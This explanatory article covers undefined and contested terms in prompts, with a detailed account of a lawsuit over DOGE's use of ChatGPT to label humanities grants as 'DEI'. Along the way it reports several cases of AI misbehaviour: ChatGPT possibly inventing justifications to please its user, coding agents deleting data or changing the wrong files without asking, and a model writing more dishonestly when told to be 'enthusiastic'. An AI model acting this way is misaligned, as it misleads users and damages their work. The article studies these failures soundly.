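# Undefined and vague terms in prompts: why a language model may read a word differently from its user, and how to check

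## Ambiguous, vague and contested words in a prompt

A prompt is the text that a person gives to a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to tell it what to produce. People write prompts in ordinary language, which is full of words that competent speakers apply differently. Someone who asks for a concise summary, or for a list of the harmful comments under an article, has some idea of what they want but seldom explains it in the prompt. An undefined term is a word or phrase, such as "concise" or "harmful" in these requests, that affects the output but that the user does not define in the prompt. The model still answers based on some reading of the word, and the user may never learn which one.

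A term can be undefined in several ways, and each needs a different fix. Philosophers and linguists drew most of these distinctions long before language models existed.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

A term is ambiguous when it has two or more separate meanings and the prompt does not say which one its author intends. "Bat", for example, can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, though the rest of the sentence usually makes clear which. Words of judgement cause more trouble. "Harmful", an example from *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things. If a moderator asks a model to remove harmful comments and is thinking of threats, the model may also remove an accurate but damning restaurant review because it harms the owner's reputation.

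A term is vague when it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Tall", for example, is about height. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, analyses it as "whose height exceeds t", where nothing in the language fixes t, and notes that the question whether a man of 180 cm is tall has no absolute answer. That man is a borderline case, meaning one on which competent readers of the term could reasonably disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats borderline cases as the general hallmark of vagueness and gives "bald" as an example of a word that is vague but not ambiguous.

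Some cases look borderline only because a fact is missing. A moderator who cannot tell whether a comment is a threat may be able to tell after reading the whole thread, so more context in the prompt helps. Other cases stay doubtful however much anyone finds out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness calls these absolute borderline cases and gives the example of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. More context does not settle these cases, so somebody has to decide whether the word applies.

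One way to tell ambiguity from vagueness is to compare how far apart the possible readings are. Égré points out that "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", two readings of "tall", are close, while the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. A model that misreads an ambiguous word can therefore answer about the wrong thing entirely, whereas misreading a vague word shifts the cutoff, which matters a great deal if many items fall near it.

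Many words are both ambiguous and vague. Even after the moderator has settled on emotional harm, it is unclear whether a sarcastic reply is bad enough to count. Writers also use the labels differently. Égré counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity" to cover both. The distinction is useful when repairing a prompt, because an ambiguous word needs a choice from a short list of meanings, while a vague one needs a cutoff or some examples on either side of it.

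"Concise" is more awkwardly vague than "tall" because no single scale measures it. Égré observes that a word like "intelligent" leaves open which qualities matter and how to weigh them. For "concise", the qualities include the number of words, how much of the original survives, and how much the writer may assume the reader already knows. Its meaning also depends on the task and the reader. Eighty words is very short for a summary of a court judgment but long for a weather alert.

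### Contested terms

A contested term is one whose correct meaning people dispute because they disagree about values or politics. One example is "DEI", the American abbreviation for diversity, equity and inclusion. In April 2025, UMass Amherst pollsters asked 1,000 Americans to describe briefly what DEI meant to them. Both Democrats and Republicans appealed to equality, but Democrats generally described efforts to secure equal opportunity by correcting existing biases, while Republicans generally described a threat to decisions based on merit.

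People also react differently to the abbreviation than to the words it stands for. YouGov's *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* (2026) surveyed 1,091 adult US citizens. When asked about "diversity", "equity" and "inclusion" separately, between 63% and 65% had a favourable opinion of each, compared with 54% for "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion (DEI) programs". Very unfavourable opinions were at 13% for the separate words and 24% for the programs. Part of the gap may come from the word "programs", since people can like an ideal but dislike what an institution does in its name. Either way, a prompt that says "DEI" does not mean the same to its readers as one that lists the three words.

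Gallie gave the philosophical account of such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), with art, democracy and the Christian tradition in mind. He imagines a championship in a bowling game with no points or judges, where the title belongs to whichever team plays the game best. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. They are all talking about the same game and have real arguments, but they disagree about how much each part of good bowling should count. Gallie sets several conditions for such a concept. It must credit somebody with a valued achievement, and that achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently and be open to change as circumstances change. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the word.

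Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, argues that people tend to treat a conceptual disagreement as a problem for sharper definitions or better data, but that neither will end a disagreement over an essentially contested concept. Bowker adds that not every contested concept is essentially contested. "DEI" arguably is not, because for many of its critics the term names no achievement. "Equality", the value behind both sets of answers in the UMass poll, fits Gallie's conditions better. But a term need not meet all of those conditions to cause trouble in a prompt. A definition of "DEI" can make clear what the prompt's author means, and people on the other side will still say that the definition is wrong.

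It is also unclear exactly what counts as "DEI". An executive order of January 2025 told US agencies to terminate "equity-related" grants and contracts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reproduces an appeals court opinion on that order. According to the opinion, the National Science Foundation refused to approve a travel request from a researcher with a project on gender disparities and diversity in the sciences, because the agency was uncertain whether the project fitted the president's orders. The plaintiffs complained that the order never defines "equity-related", and the court did not supply a definition. It held that the Constitution allows more vagueness when a government decides what to fund than when it regulates conduct, and left challenges to particular terminations for separate lawsuits.

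### Underspecification

A prompt can leave too much open even when every word in it is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which does not specify whether the meat should arrive cooked. A customer who gets it raw will complain in a restaurant but not in a butcher's shop, even though "filet mignon" means the same in both places.

A prompt is underspecified when its author omits a requirement that matters, so that several incompatible outputs would all satisfy the prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt for a travel adviser that specifies the task and a friendly tone but doesn't mention visas. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and measured how often models met each one without being told. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement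 more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones met more of the unstated requirements, so current models probably do better. The pattern still makes sense, because a model is better at supplying what nearly everybody wants than what depends on the situation.

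An undefined term is one source of underspecification, the case where the missing requirement is a definition. The same few words show how the problems overlap:

| Term | Separate meanings? | Unclear edge? | Dispute over values? | What the prompt often omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "harmful" | Yes | Yes, within each kind of harm | Often | Harm to whom |
| "tall" | No | Yes | No | Compared with whom |
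| "DEI" | Partly: three ideals, or the programmes that carry their name | Yes | Yes | Which activities count |
| "concise" | No | Yes, on several scales at once | Rarely | Who will read the text, and why |

### Where a definition can fail

The obvious way to fix an undefined term is to define it, but the definition can still fail. It can give the wrong meaning, or it can give the right meaning and leave people unable to agree on which cases it covers.

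Suppose Marta and Owen both accept a dictionary-style definition of a concise summary as one that gives the necessary information in few words. Each summarises the same meeting. Marta writes, "Launch moved from 3 March to 14 April because of a payment bug." Owen writes, "Launch moved from 3 March to 14 April because refunds fail for customers who pay in euros. Priya owns the fix, due 20 March. If it slips, the team launches without euro payments."

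Marta rejects Owen's version as not concise because a reader who wants the new date has to get through 33 words instead of 13. Owen rejects Marta's because it leaves out who has to do what, which he considers necessary. Both understand the definition, but they will keep disagreeing about what is "necessary" until somebody says who the summary is for.

Quite possibly, neither of them could have stated their rule before seeing the other's attempt. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) study descriptions like "originality", which in an essay might mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. They argue that users may be unable to say what they mean at first and may discover the relevant distinctions only when they see the description applied. If that is right, a user's intended meaning is sometimes incomplete, and checking the model's reading also helps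 the user work out what they mean.

### What the model says and what it does

When asked what "enthusiastic" means, a model will state a definition close to a dictionary entry. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) instead study a term's "operational semantics", which is how the model's output changes when the term is added to the prompt. For example, one can compare the model's responses to "write an article about cats" and "write an enthusiastic article about cats". One pair is weak evidence, so the comparison has to cover many prompts.

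A model's definition of a word can differ from the word's effect on its output. Jones and colleagues found that adding "enthusiastic" to prompts for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, made its text more dishonest 97% of the time. No ordinary definition of "enthusiastic" mentions dishonesty, so asking the model to define the word would probably not have revealed the problem. Larger and newer models may well not share this particular fault, but it is still worth checking outputs as well as definitions because the two could differ for other words.

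The gap is harder to notice for two reasons. First, many prompts are system prompts, standing instructions that an application's developer places ahead of each conversation, usually out of the user's sight, as with the travel adviser. An undefined term there affects every conversation, and the people who see the results cannot see the term. Second, the same prompt can give different outputs on repeated runs. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text. Many continuations are possible for any input, and an application commonly draws one at random according to their probabilities. A model may therefore classify a borderline comment as harmful on one run and not on another, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

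Models usually answer an unclear request, where a colleague might ask what it meant. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When just given the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. These rates are out of date because the models were of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tested newer models and found that high accuracy does not always come with good judgement about when to ask.

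It is less certain why models behave this way. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the training data is responsible. Companies train models on human ratings of single replies, and a rater who sees only one reply may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much to a clarifying question. A model also often lacks the shared background that tells a colleague what is odd about a request, and people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes. A misreading can do harm when the model acts instead of writing. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes agents that take "clean up" to mean deleting table rows with missing values, and delete them without asking.

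### Terms that sort and terms that shape

How to check a term depends on what it does in the prompt. A sorting term divides cases into those it covers and those it doesn't. "Harmful" is a sorting term when the model must decide which comments to remove, and so is "DEI" in a real prompt that asked whether humanities grants related to it. A style term affects the length, tone or amount of explanation in the text the model writes. "Concise" and "enthusiastic" are usually style terms.

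With a sorting term, the author can collect examples, decide the right answer for each, and count how often the model disagrees. A style term has no single right answer, because many different summaries could all be acceptably concise. To check a style term, the author has to compare what the model writes with and without the word, and judge whether the difference is what they wanted. "Concise" is a style term in "write a concise summary" but a sorting term in "send back every summary that is not concise". For the second prompt, Marta and Owen would have to label some summaries before they could tell whether the model had sorted correctly.

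## The prompt that asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants related to DEI

In March 2025 Justin Fox, a US government employee, sorted more than a thousand grants by asking ChatGPT whether each project related to "DEI". He never told it what he meant by the term. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects. The government then terminated nearly all of them, and scholarly associations and grant holders sued. Their lawsuit made public the prompt, ChatGPT's answers and Fox's testimony under oath. The fullest account is Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued in New York on 7 May 2026.

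### How the review worked

President Trump had issued two relevant orders on 20 January 2025. In one, he told agencies to terminate DEI programmes and grants as far as the law allowed, and in the other he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable.

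Fox and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, both of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Trump had created DOGE that year to cut federal spending. Neither man had experience of awarding grants or judging humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He then used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI in the grants that the staff had rated "not applicable", to justify terminating more of them.

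Fox sent every description with the same prompt. It began with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", followed by the instructions "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and "Begin with 'Yes.' or 'No.' followed by a brief explanation." According to a list of the evidence published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions, and the prompt also included the sentence "Do not use 'this initiative' or 'this description' in your response."

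ChatGPT received only the short project summary from the agency's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not look at the grant applications or the projects' websites, and that he considered the summaries thorough.

The government admitted that Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of "DEI" and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. 404 Media's *I Watched 6 Hours of DOGE Bro Testimony* reports that Fox later refused to say what he counted as DEI when lawyers questioned him. Black Enterprise quotes him as saying that his understanding "was exactly what was in the EO" (the executive order).

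The order on DEI probably didn't help much in defining the term. McMahon notes that the order on "gender ideology" defined that phrase, but she mentions no definition of DEI in the other order, which also contains the disputed phrase "equity-related".

Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to terminate. In the first days of April, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million and spared about 40. McMahon counts 1,057 that lost their funding because of the DEI label. Fox's final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, so this count is not the number of times ChatGPT answered yes. The other terminated grants did not have the label, so a project could lose its funding even if ChatGPT answered "No."

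### What ChatGPT answered

Some of the "Yes" answers are hard to connect with any ordinary meaning of DEI. These examples all come from McMahon's opinion:

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation for "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses but left out of the Hebrew Bible | It would give "important insight into Jewish thought" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building and waste codes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics |
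| Digitising flap books so that readers can still use the moving parts | "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
| A whaling museum's new pavilion for a whale skeleton | It would create "an inclusive and impactful experience" |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture |

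The whaling museum used the word "inclusive" in its own description, apparently to mean that the exhibition would suit many kinds of visitor. ChatGPT treated the word as a sign of DEI. For the plastics project, ChatGPT summarised the work and added the tag "#DEI" without explaining the connection.

ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. McMahon does not quote its explanation, but she infers that it answered this way because the study was about a threat to a particular ethnic and religious group. She points out that the first Trump administration had condemned China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

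She found that in hundreds of other cases, the explanation rested solely on race, gender or another legally protected characteristic. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT labelled it DEI because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights".

ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No". A project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature got a "No" because it "focuses on veterans". A series of discussions about Chinese American veterans got a "Yes" because it would recognise their contributions. McMahon treats the difference as a racial distinction, and the explanations support that. But the pair is an imperfect test of how ChatGPT read "DEI", because the projects also differed in purpose. The first was a reading programme, and the second set out to honour the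 veterans.

### Three readings of the same term

Whether an answer was wrong depends on what "DEI" means, and the people involved in the case disagreed about its meaning. Fox testified that the Colfax documentary was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman at the time, testified that the documentary was not DEI.

McDonald disagreed with ChatGPT about several other projects. One would have digitised African-American newspapers from mid-twentieth-century California, and ChatGPT had labelled it DEI for "sharing underrepresented voices". Another would have matched humanities courses to students' career prospects, and its description mentioned "underserved students". He said the flap-book explanation "mischaracterizes the grant". He also said he had no basis to conclude that a further grant would advance "a particular social or political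 point of view" of the kind he associated with DEI.

Fox therefore seems to have judged a project by its subject, while McDonald asked whether it promoted a view. McMahon also treats DEI as a view, that it is undesirable to exclude historically disadvantaged groups, but she seems more willing than McDonald to find that view in a work of history. The term is contested, and all three readings are defensible, but they lead to different answers for the same documentary.

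ChatGPT's reading therefore matched Fox's on the Colfax documentary. Fox also defended ChatGPT's "Yes" for a film about Jewish women whom the Nazis had used as slave labour. It is less clear whether he would have agreed with the plastics or flap-book answers if he had examined them in March 2025. McMahon found no evidence that he or Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked whether an explanation made sense.

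McDonald noticed problems even though nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the explanations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects should keep their funding if the explanation showed no DEI component. He added that the decision was Fox's, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. His email suggests that the brief explanation was the most useful thing the prompt asked for, because he would have had much less to object to with only a "Yes" in each row.

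### The ruling

The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. It said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

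She ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** NEH grants pay for private people's work, not for the government's own message, so the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes the views expressed. McMahon held that it had done so with grants it saw as DEI, and that it had also unlawfully penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection.** DOGE had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to pick out grants. Fox testified that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's conception of DEI would not discriminate by race.
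- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave the power to make NEH grants to the agency's chairperson and gave DOGE no power over them at all.

None of these grounds depends on how well ChatGPT understood the term. The government had argued that the court would need to check whether each grant was properly labelled, and McMahon answered, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." A better definition of "DEI" would therefore not have made the terminations lawful. It might have kept the whaling museum from being labelled DEI, but DOGE would still have had no authority to terminate any grants, and grants would still have been singled out for a disfavoured viewpoint.

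McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from ending the same grants on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay out the money immediately.

McMahon's ruling could be appealed when she issued it. The plaintiffs already had a separate appeal under way over the closing of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS had filed it in the federal appeals court in New York on 1 August 2025, after an earlier decision dismissed some of its claims, and the court refused to speed up the case that September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. After McMahon's ruling, ACLS (2026) said that it would continue with this appeal and that the court would hear arguments on 29 May 2026.

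### What each part of the prompt could explain

The words "relate at all" set a very low threshold, because a single weak link is enough for a "Yes". Most work in the humanities concerns some group of people and their culture, so most of it relates to diversity in some way. This could explain the answers about the Dutch house and the writings attributed to Moses. Read literally, some of these answers may be correct. But Fox's spreadsheets recorded them in a column headed "Yes / No DEI?", so an answer to whether a project had any connection with DEI became an answer to whether it was DEI.

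The low threshold may have been deliberate. Fox testified that he wanted ChatGPT "to pull out anything related to DEI". That is a reasonable way to make a first selection if somebody then reads the results, but nobody at DOGE appears to have read them.

Without a definition of "DEI", ChatGPT could count a project as DEI because of its subject, the view it promoted, or just its use of a word like "inclusive". The missing definition could explain the answers about the whaling museum and the flap books, and the many answers that depended on race or gender. The prompt could have ruled out one of the main readings with one sentence saying whether a project's subject was enough or whether the project had to promote a particular view.

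The phrase "the following" in the prompt referred to a summary, which may leave out the information needed to decide whether a grant relates to DEI. Defining "DEI" would not fix this. If "DEI" meant promoting a view, for example, ChatGPT would often have needed to see the application to know whether a project did that.

The limit of "Less than 120 characters" allows about twenty words, which is too few to weigh reasons for and against. ChatGPT did not always keep to it. The plastics answer has 178 characters and contains "This description", a phrase the prompt's last sentence prohibited. Either ChatGPT failed to follow both instructions or Fox did not use the same wording every time.

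The order of the reply may have mattered more than its length. ChatGPT had to give its verdict first, and a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the explanation could not change the "Yes" or "No" before it. The exception would be a version of ChatGPT that works through a problem before it starts to reply.

The prompt required a **"Yes" or "No"** answer, so ChatGPT had no way to indicate that a case was borderline or that the summary was too short to judge. The agency's own staff had used three grades and a "not applicable" option. The forced choice could lead ChatGPT to answer "Yes" for a weak association, especially because the question included the words "relate at all".

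McMahon suggests a further cause that doesn't depend on any one phrase. She writes that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them to please the user. Language models do tend to agree with their users, and an explanation like the one for plastics looks like an attempt to justify an answer already given. But the repetition would matter mainly if Fox sent many descriptions in one conversation, where ChatGPT's input would include the earlier requests. In separate conversations, it would normally have received one request at a time. McMahon does not say which he did, and the "No" for the West Texas project shows that ChatGPT did not agree every time.

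The low threshold, the undefined term, the short summaries and the forced choice were all present together, so the evidence in the case cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require sending the same descriptions to the same version of ChatGPT again, changing one part of the prompt at a time.

Discovering that something was wrong would have been much easier. A trial on a few dozen descriptions that people had already labelled would have exposed ChatGPT's broad reading, and Fox had such labels. The staff had rated these grants "not applicable", so every "Yes" from ChatGPT contradicted somebody who knew the agency's work, but Fox treated those grants as additional ones to terminate.

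## Why a model's reading of a term differs from the user's

Fox's prompt did not define "DEI", so ChatGPT's reading of the term must have come from elsewhere. Five things can make a model read a word differently from its user: the mix of text it learned from, its later training, context missing from the prompt, the text around the word, and a change of model or version. Several can affect the same answer, and one odd answer seldom shows which was responsible. Researchers have tested some of these causes much more directly than others.

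### Training text from many communities

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. People use the same words differently across the court judgments, advertisements, forum posts and other texts in that collection. For example, a lawyer and somebody sending a text message would expect a "brief" answer to be different lengths. The model learns from all of these uses, and the rest of the prompt affects which one it follows. If the prompt is short, the model will probably follow a common use, which may not be the user's.

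People differ in what they mean by a word more than they expect. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge how similar concepts were and which features each had. They estimated that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 versions of their meaning. Participants also tended to believe, wrongly, that other people shared their version, which may be one reason users leave terms undefined.

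People disagree about what probability words such as "unlikely" and "almost certain" mean, so a model has to choose a meaning. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and most of their numbers were close to people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

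Some people put "possible" near zero and others put it near 50, a split that the human average doesn't show. A model's answer of 51 is therefore close to the second group's reading but far from the first's. When the researchers also asked for a reason, the numbers that several of the stronger models gave for "possible" varied more between runs. These models may have learned both readings, but the researchers did not test whether the answers fell into two groups.

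More context can help a model interpret a word that has a special meaning in one community. *IYKYK* (2025) tested models on the vocabulary of two extremist communities, the white supremacist forum Stormfront and online "incel" groups. With little context, the models often gave wrong definitions for words with more than one meaning. Adding one example post considerably improved the results for Stormfront. The post may have helped the models choose between meanings they had already learned, or given them enough information to work out a new one.

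A model's reading may differ from the user's more for some kinds of language than for others. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared human forums with matching forums on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents and the humans used the same words differently, most of all in forums about personal feelings and philosophy. The paper compared how each group writes, so it doesn't show that a model would misread a request containing those words.

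It is well established that people use words differently, and the training text must contain those differences. Showing that this mixture caused a particular misreading is much harder, because these studies examined the models' answers and did not vary their training text.

### Default habits from later training

After this first stage, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give replies that people like. This training gives the model defaults for whatever the prompt doesn't specify, such as reply length and the number of warnings. A style word adjusts these defaults, so a "concise" reply from a model that normally writes 600 words could easily be longer than an ordinary reply from one that normally writes 150.

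Developers document some of these habits. OpenAI calls GPT-5.5's default style "more concise and direct" and recommends adding guidance on warmth for customer-facing products. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* lists reply length among the behaviours that most often need adjusting. According to the technology blog Noqta, Opus 5's conversational replies are longer by default than those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The models therefore start from different default lengths when a user asks for a "concise" reply.

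Models also differ in how literally they take an instruction. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 interprets prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". If a user asks such a model to "mention any risks" but means only the two main ones, the model may list every risk it can find.

Later training may also narrow the range of meanings that a model uses. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, had language models simulate populations of individuals and measured how much concepts varied between those individuals. No model matched the variety among people. Models trained on human or AI feedback generally showed less variety than versions trained only to follow instructions. This supports the idea that feedback pushes a model towards one standard reading, although the models tested are now old.

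*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models used "many" more narrowly than people did for quantities in pictures. The middle half of people's uses spanned 30 points, compared with 20 for models trained to follow instructions. This comparison does not show that later training caused the difference.

There is good evidence that models have different default habits, but less about how a habit changes the meaning of a particular word. That effect can be hard to predict, as with the link between "enthusiastic" and dishonesty in Llama 3.

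### Missing context

Anthropic compares Claude to a very able new employee who doesn't yet know how the user's workplace does things. A colleague who had worked with Marta and Owen for a year would probably know whether their meeting summaries were for people who wanted a date or for people who had work to do. A model has this information only if it appears in the prompt or elsewhere in its context.

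Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what happens when an instruction leaves out something its author knows. They gave 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting a disused branch of code, to coding agents (programs in which a language model runs commands and changes files). They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how exactly it named the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. The less exact versions used phrases such as "the old one" or "the stale config", which fitted several objects.

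When the agent acted, it changed the right thing and nothing else 67.9% of the time if the instruction named the object exactly, but 8.6% of the time if the description of the object was least exact. Making the action less clear had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent that knows which file the user means can often work out what to do with it, but its environment may not show which of several old files the user means, in which case it should ask.

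The agents often did not ask. In the runs where they acted, they changed the wrong thing or more than the task required 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent. How often a model asked also depended on the program around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, but in only 10.5% inside another tool, OpenCode. All the models were small or mid-sized, and the researchers had switched off the tools' usual requests for permission, so these rates do not predict how often such mistakes happen in real work.

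This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the first two causes, because Ji and colleagues changed only the instruction and kept the task the same. It also fits Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that models usually supplied common formatting requirements but often missed those that depended on the situation.

### Surrounding text that outweighs the word

The rest of a prompt can matter more than the undefined word. In the case of the whaling museum's grant, for example, ChatGPT's explanation focused on the word "inclusive" in the project description. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured this effect with words that ask for a larger or smaller change.

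Tabach asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to adjust how architects in a simulated organisation divided their time among three tasks. The instruction was "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", or the same sentence with one of nine other words in place of "slightly". The model had to reply with a number for the share of time to give to innovation. It received each instruction 30 times, with the randomness setting at its lowest. The table shows the median answer.

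| Word in the instruction | Median share of time for innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 70%, depending on the word |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The ten words produced only five different medians. Choosing "mildly" over "somewhat", for example, made no difference to the result. "Moderately" produced a smaller share than "slightly", and Tabach suggests that the model may have taken it to mean "keep things moderate". It is less clear why four words led to exactly 50%. Tabach's suggestions include that 50% is common in training text and that later training rewards moderate answers. But Tabach did not test the instruction without any of these words, so 50% could be the model's usual answer to any request for more.

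In the second part, the prompt also gave the current share of time spent on innovation. Tabach used ten starting shares from 0% to 89%, with instructions such as "slightly increase" and "drastically increase". The starting share explained far more of the result than the word did, with a score of 0.782 against 0.079.

These scores measure how closely answers group together when about 3,000 of them are sorted from the smallest share to the largest. The score for starting values would be close to 1 if answers with the same starting value sat together in the list, apart from the others, and close to 0 if they were thoroughly mixed. The score of 0.782 means that knowing the starting value helps a lot in predicting where an answer falls in the list, while the score of 0.079 means that knowing the word alone helps very little.

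The two scores cannot be added to give the share that both factors explain together, because they come from separate tests that each cover only one factor. Neither test shows how a word's effect changes with the starting value, and it changes a lot. When innovation started at 25% or less, the word explained 65.3% of the variation in rank and the starting value 12.5%. Between 32% and 75%, the word explained only 6.5% and the starting value 88.0%. At 75%, all ten words had the same median result of 80%. Tabach chose where to divide the range after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

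The starting value scores high partly because Tabach measured the final share, and an increase from 75% must end between 75% and 100% whatever word the user chooses. A person doing the same task would show some of this effect too, and a smaller change is sensible when there is less room for one. But a user who has seen "significantly" produce a large change from one starting point cannot expect the same change from another.

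Near the limit, the choice of word could affect whether the model made any change. At a starting value of 89%, the five weakest words always led to a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led to a change, and the model usually explained that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" led to a change in 1 of 30 runs and "drastically" in 28, even though the two words had produced the same median in the first part.

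Tabach repeated the experiment with more randomness, which brought the total to 6,620 runs. The answers varied more, but the ten words still had only six different medians, and the starting value's score was still about ten times the word's.

The experiment tests one model on one task, using only requests for an increase. It doesn't compare the model with people, who might treat "slightly", "somewhat" and "mildly" as the same instruction. If they do, the model would be reading the words correctly. Tabach chose the ranking of the words.

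Larger models may do better. Petridis and colleagues asked models to express a probability as a phrase and then, in a separate request, to turn the phrase back into a number. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the original number by 15.0 points on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.5 for GPT-5.5. Tabach's experiment is therefore good evidence that surrounding text can outweigh a word, but it is a poor guide to how strong the effect is in a current frontier model.

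### Changes in the model or the wording

A prompt that works well can fail after a model update because the new version may have different defaults. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists response length and literal instruction following among the differences between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6. Yang and colleagues measured how much such changes affect requirements that a prompt leaves out.

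Their 60 requirements covered three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers then checked every output against all 20, using short programs or a language model whose judgements agreed with people's 95.6% of the time. They ran the main comparison on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini. On average, the models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out, although they still met the omitted requirement almost every time in 41.1% of cases.

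A model may meet a requirement that the prompt doesn't state, but an update is more likely to break that requirement than a stated one. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o with each other, and did the same with three versions of Llama 3. Most updates changed little or improved the results, but an update lowered the success rate by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o, between May and August 2024, made it 48% less likely to produce "skimmable" text. A developer who hadn't asked for skimmable text, because the model already produced it, would have had no warning.

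Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Across prompts, the success rate for an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as that for a stated one. Adding an instruction about one thing can therefore change how the model handles something the prompt never mentions.

A model's results can change when somebody rewords the prompt without meaning to change the task. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, and part of it may have the same cause. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) suspected that many earlier experiments used prompts that barely described the task. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten fuller ones that gave an instruction and listed the possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2% to 3% across the fuller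 ones.

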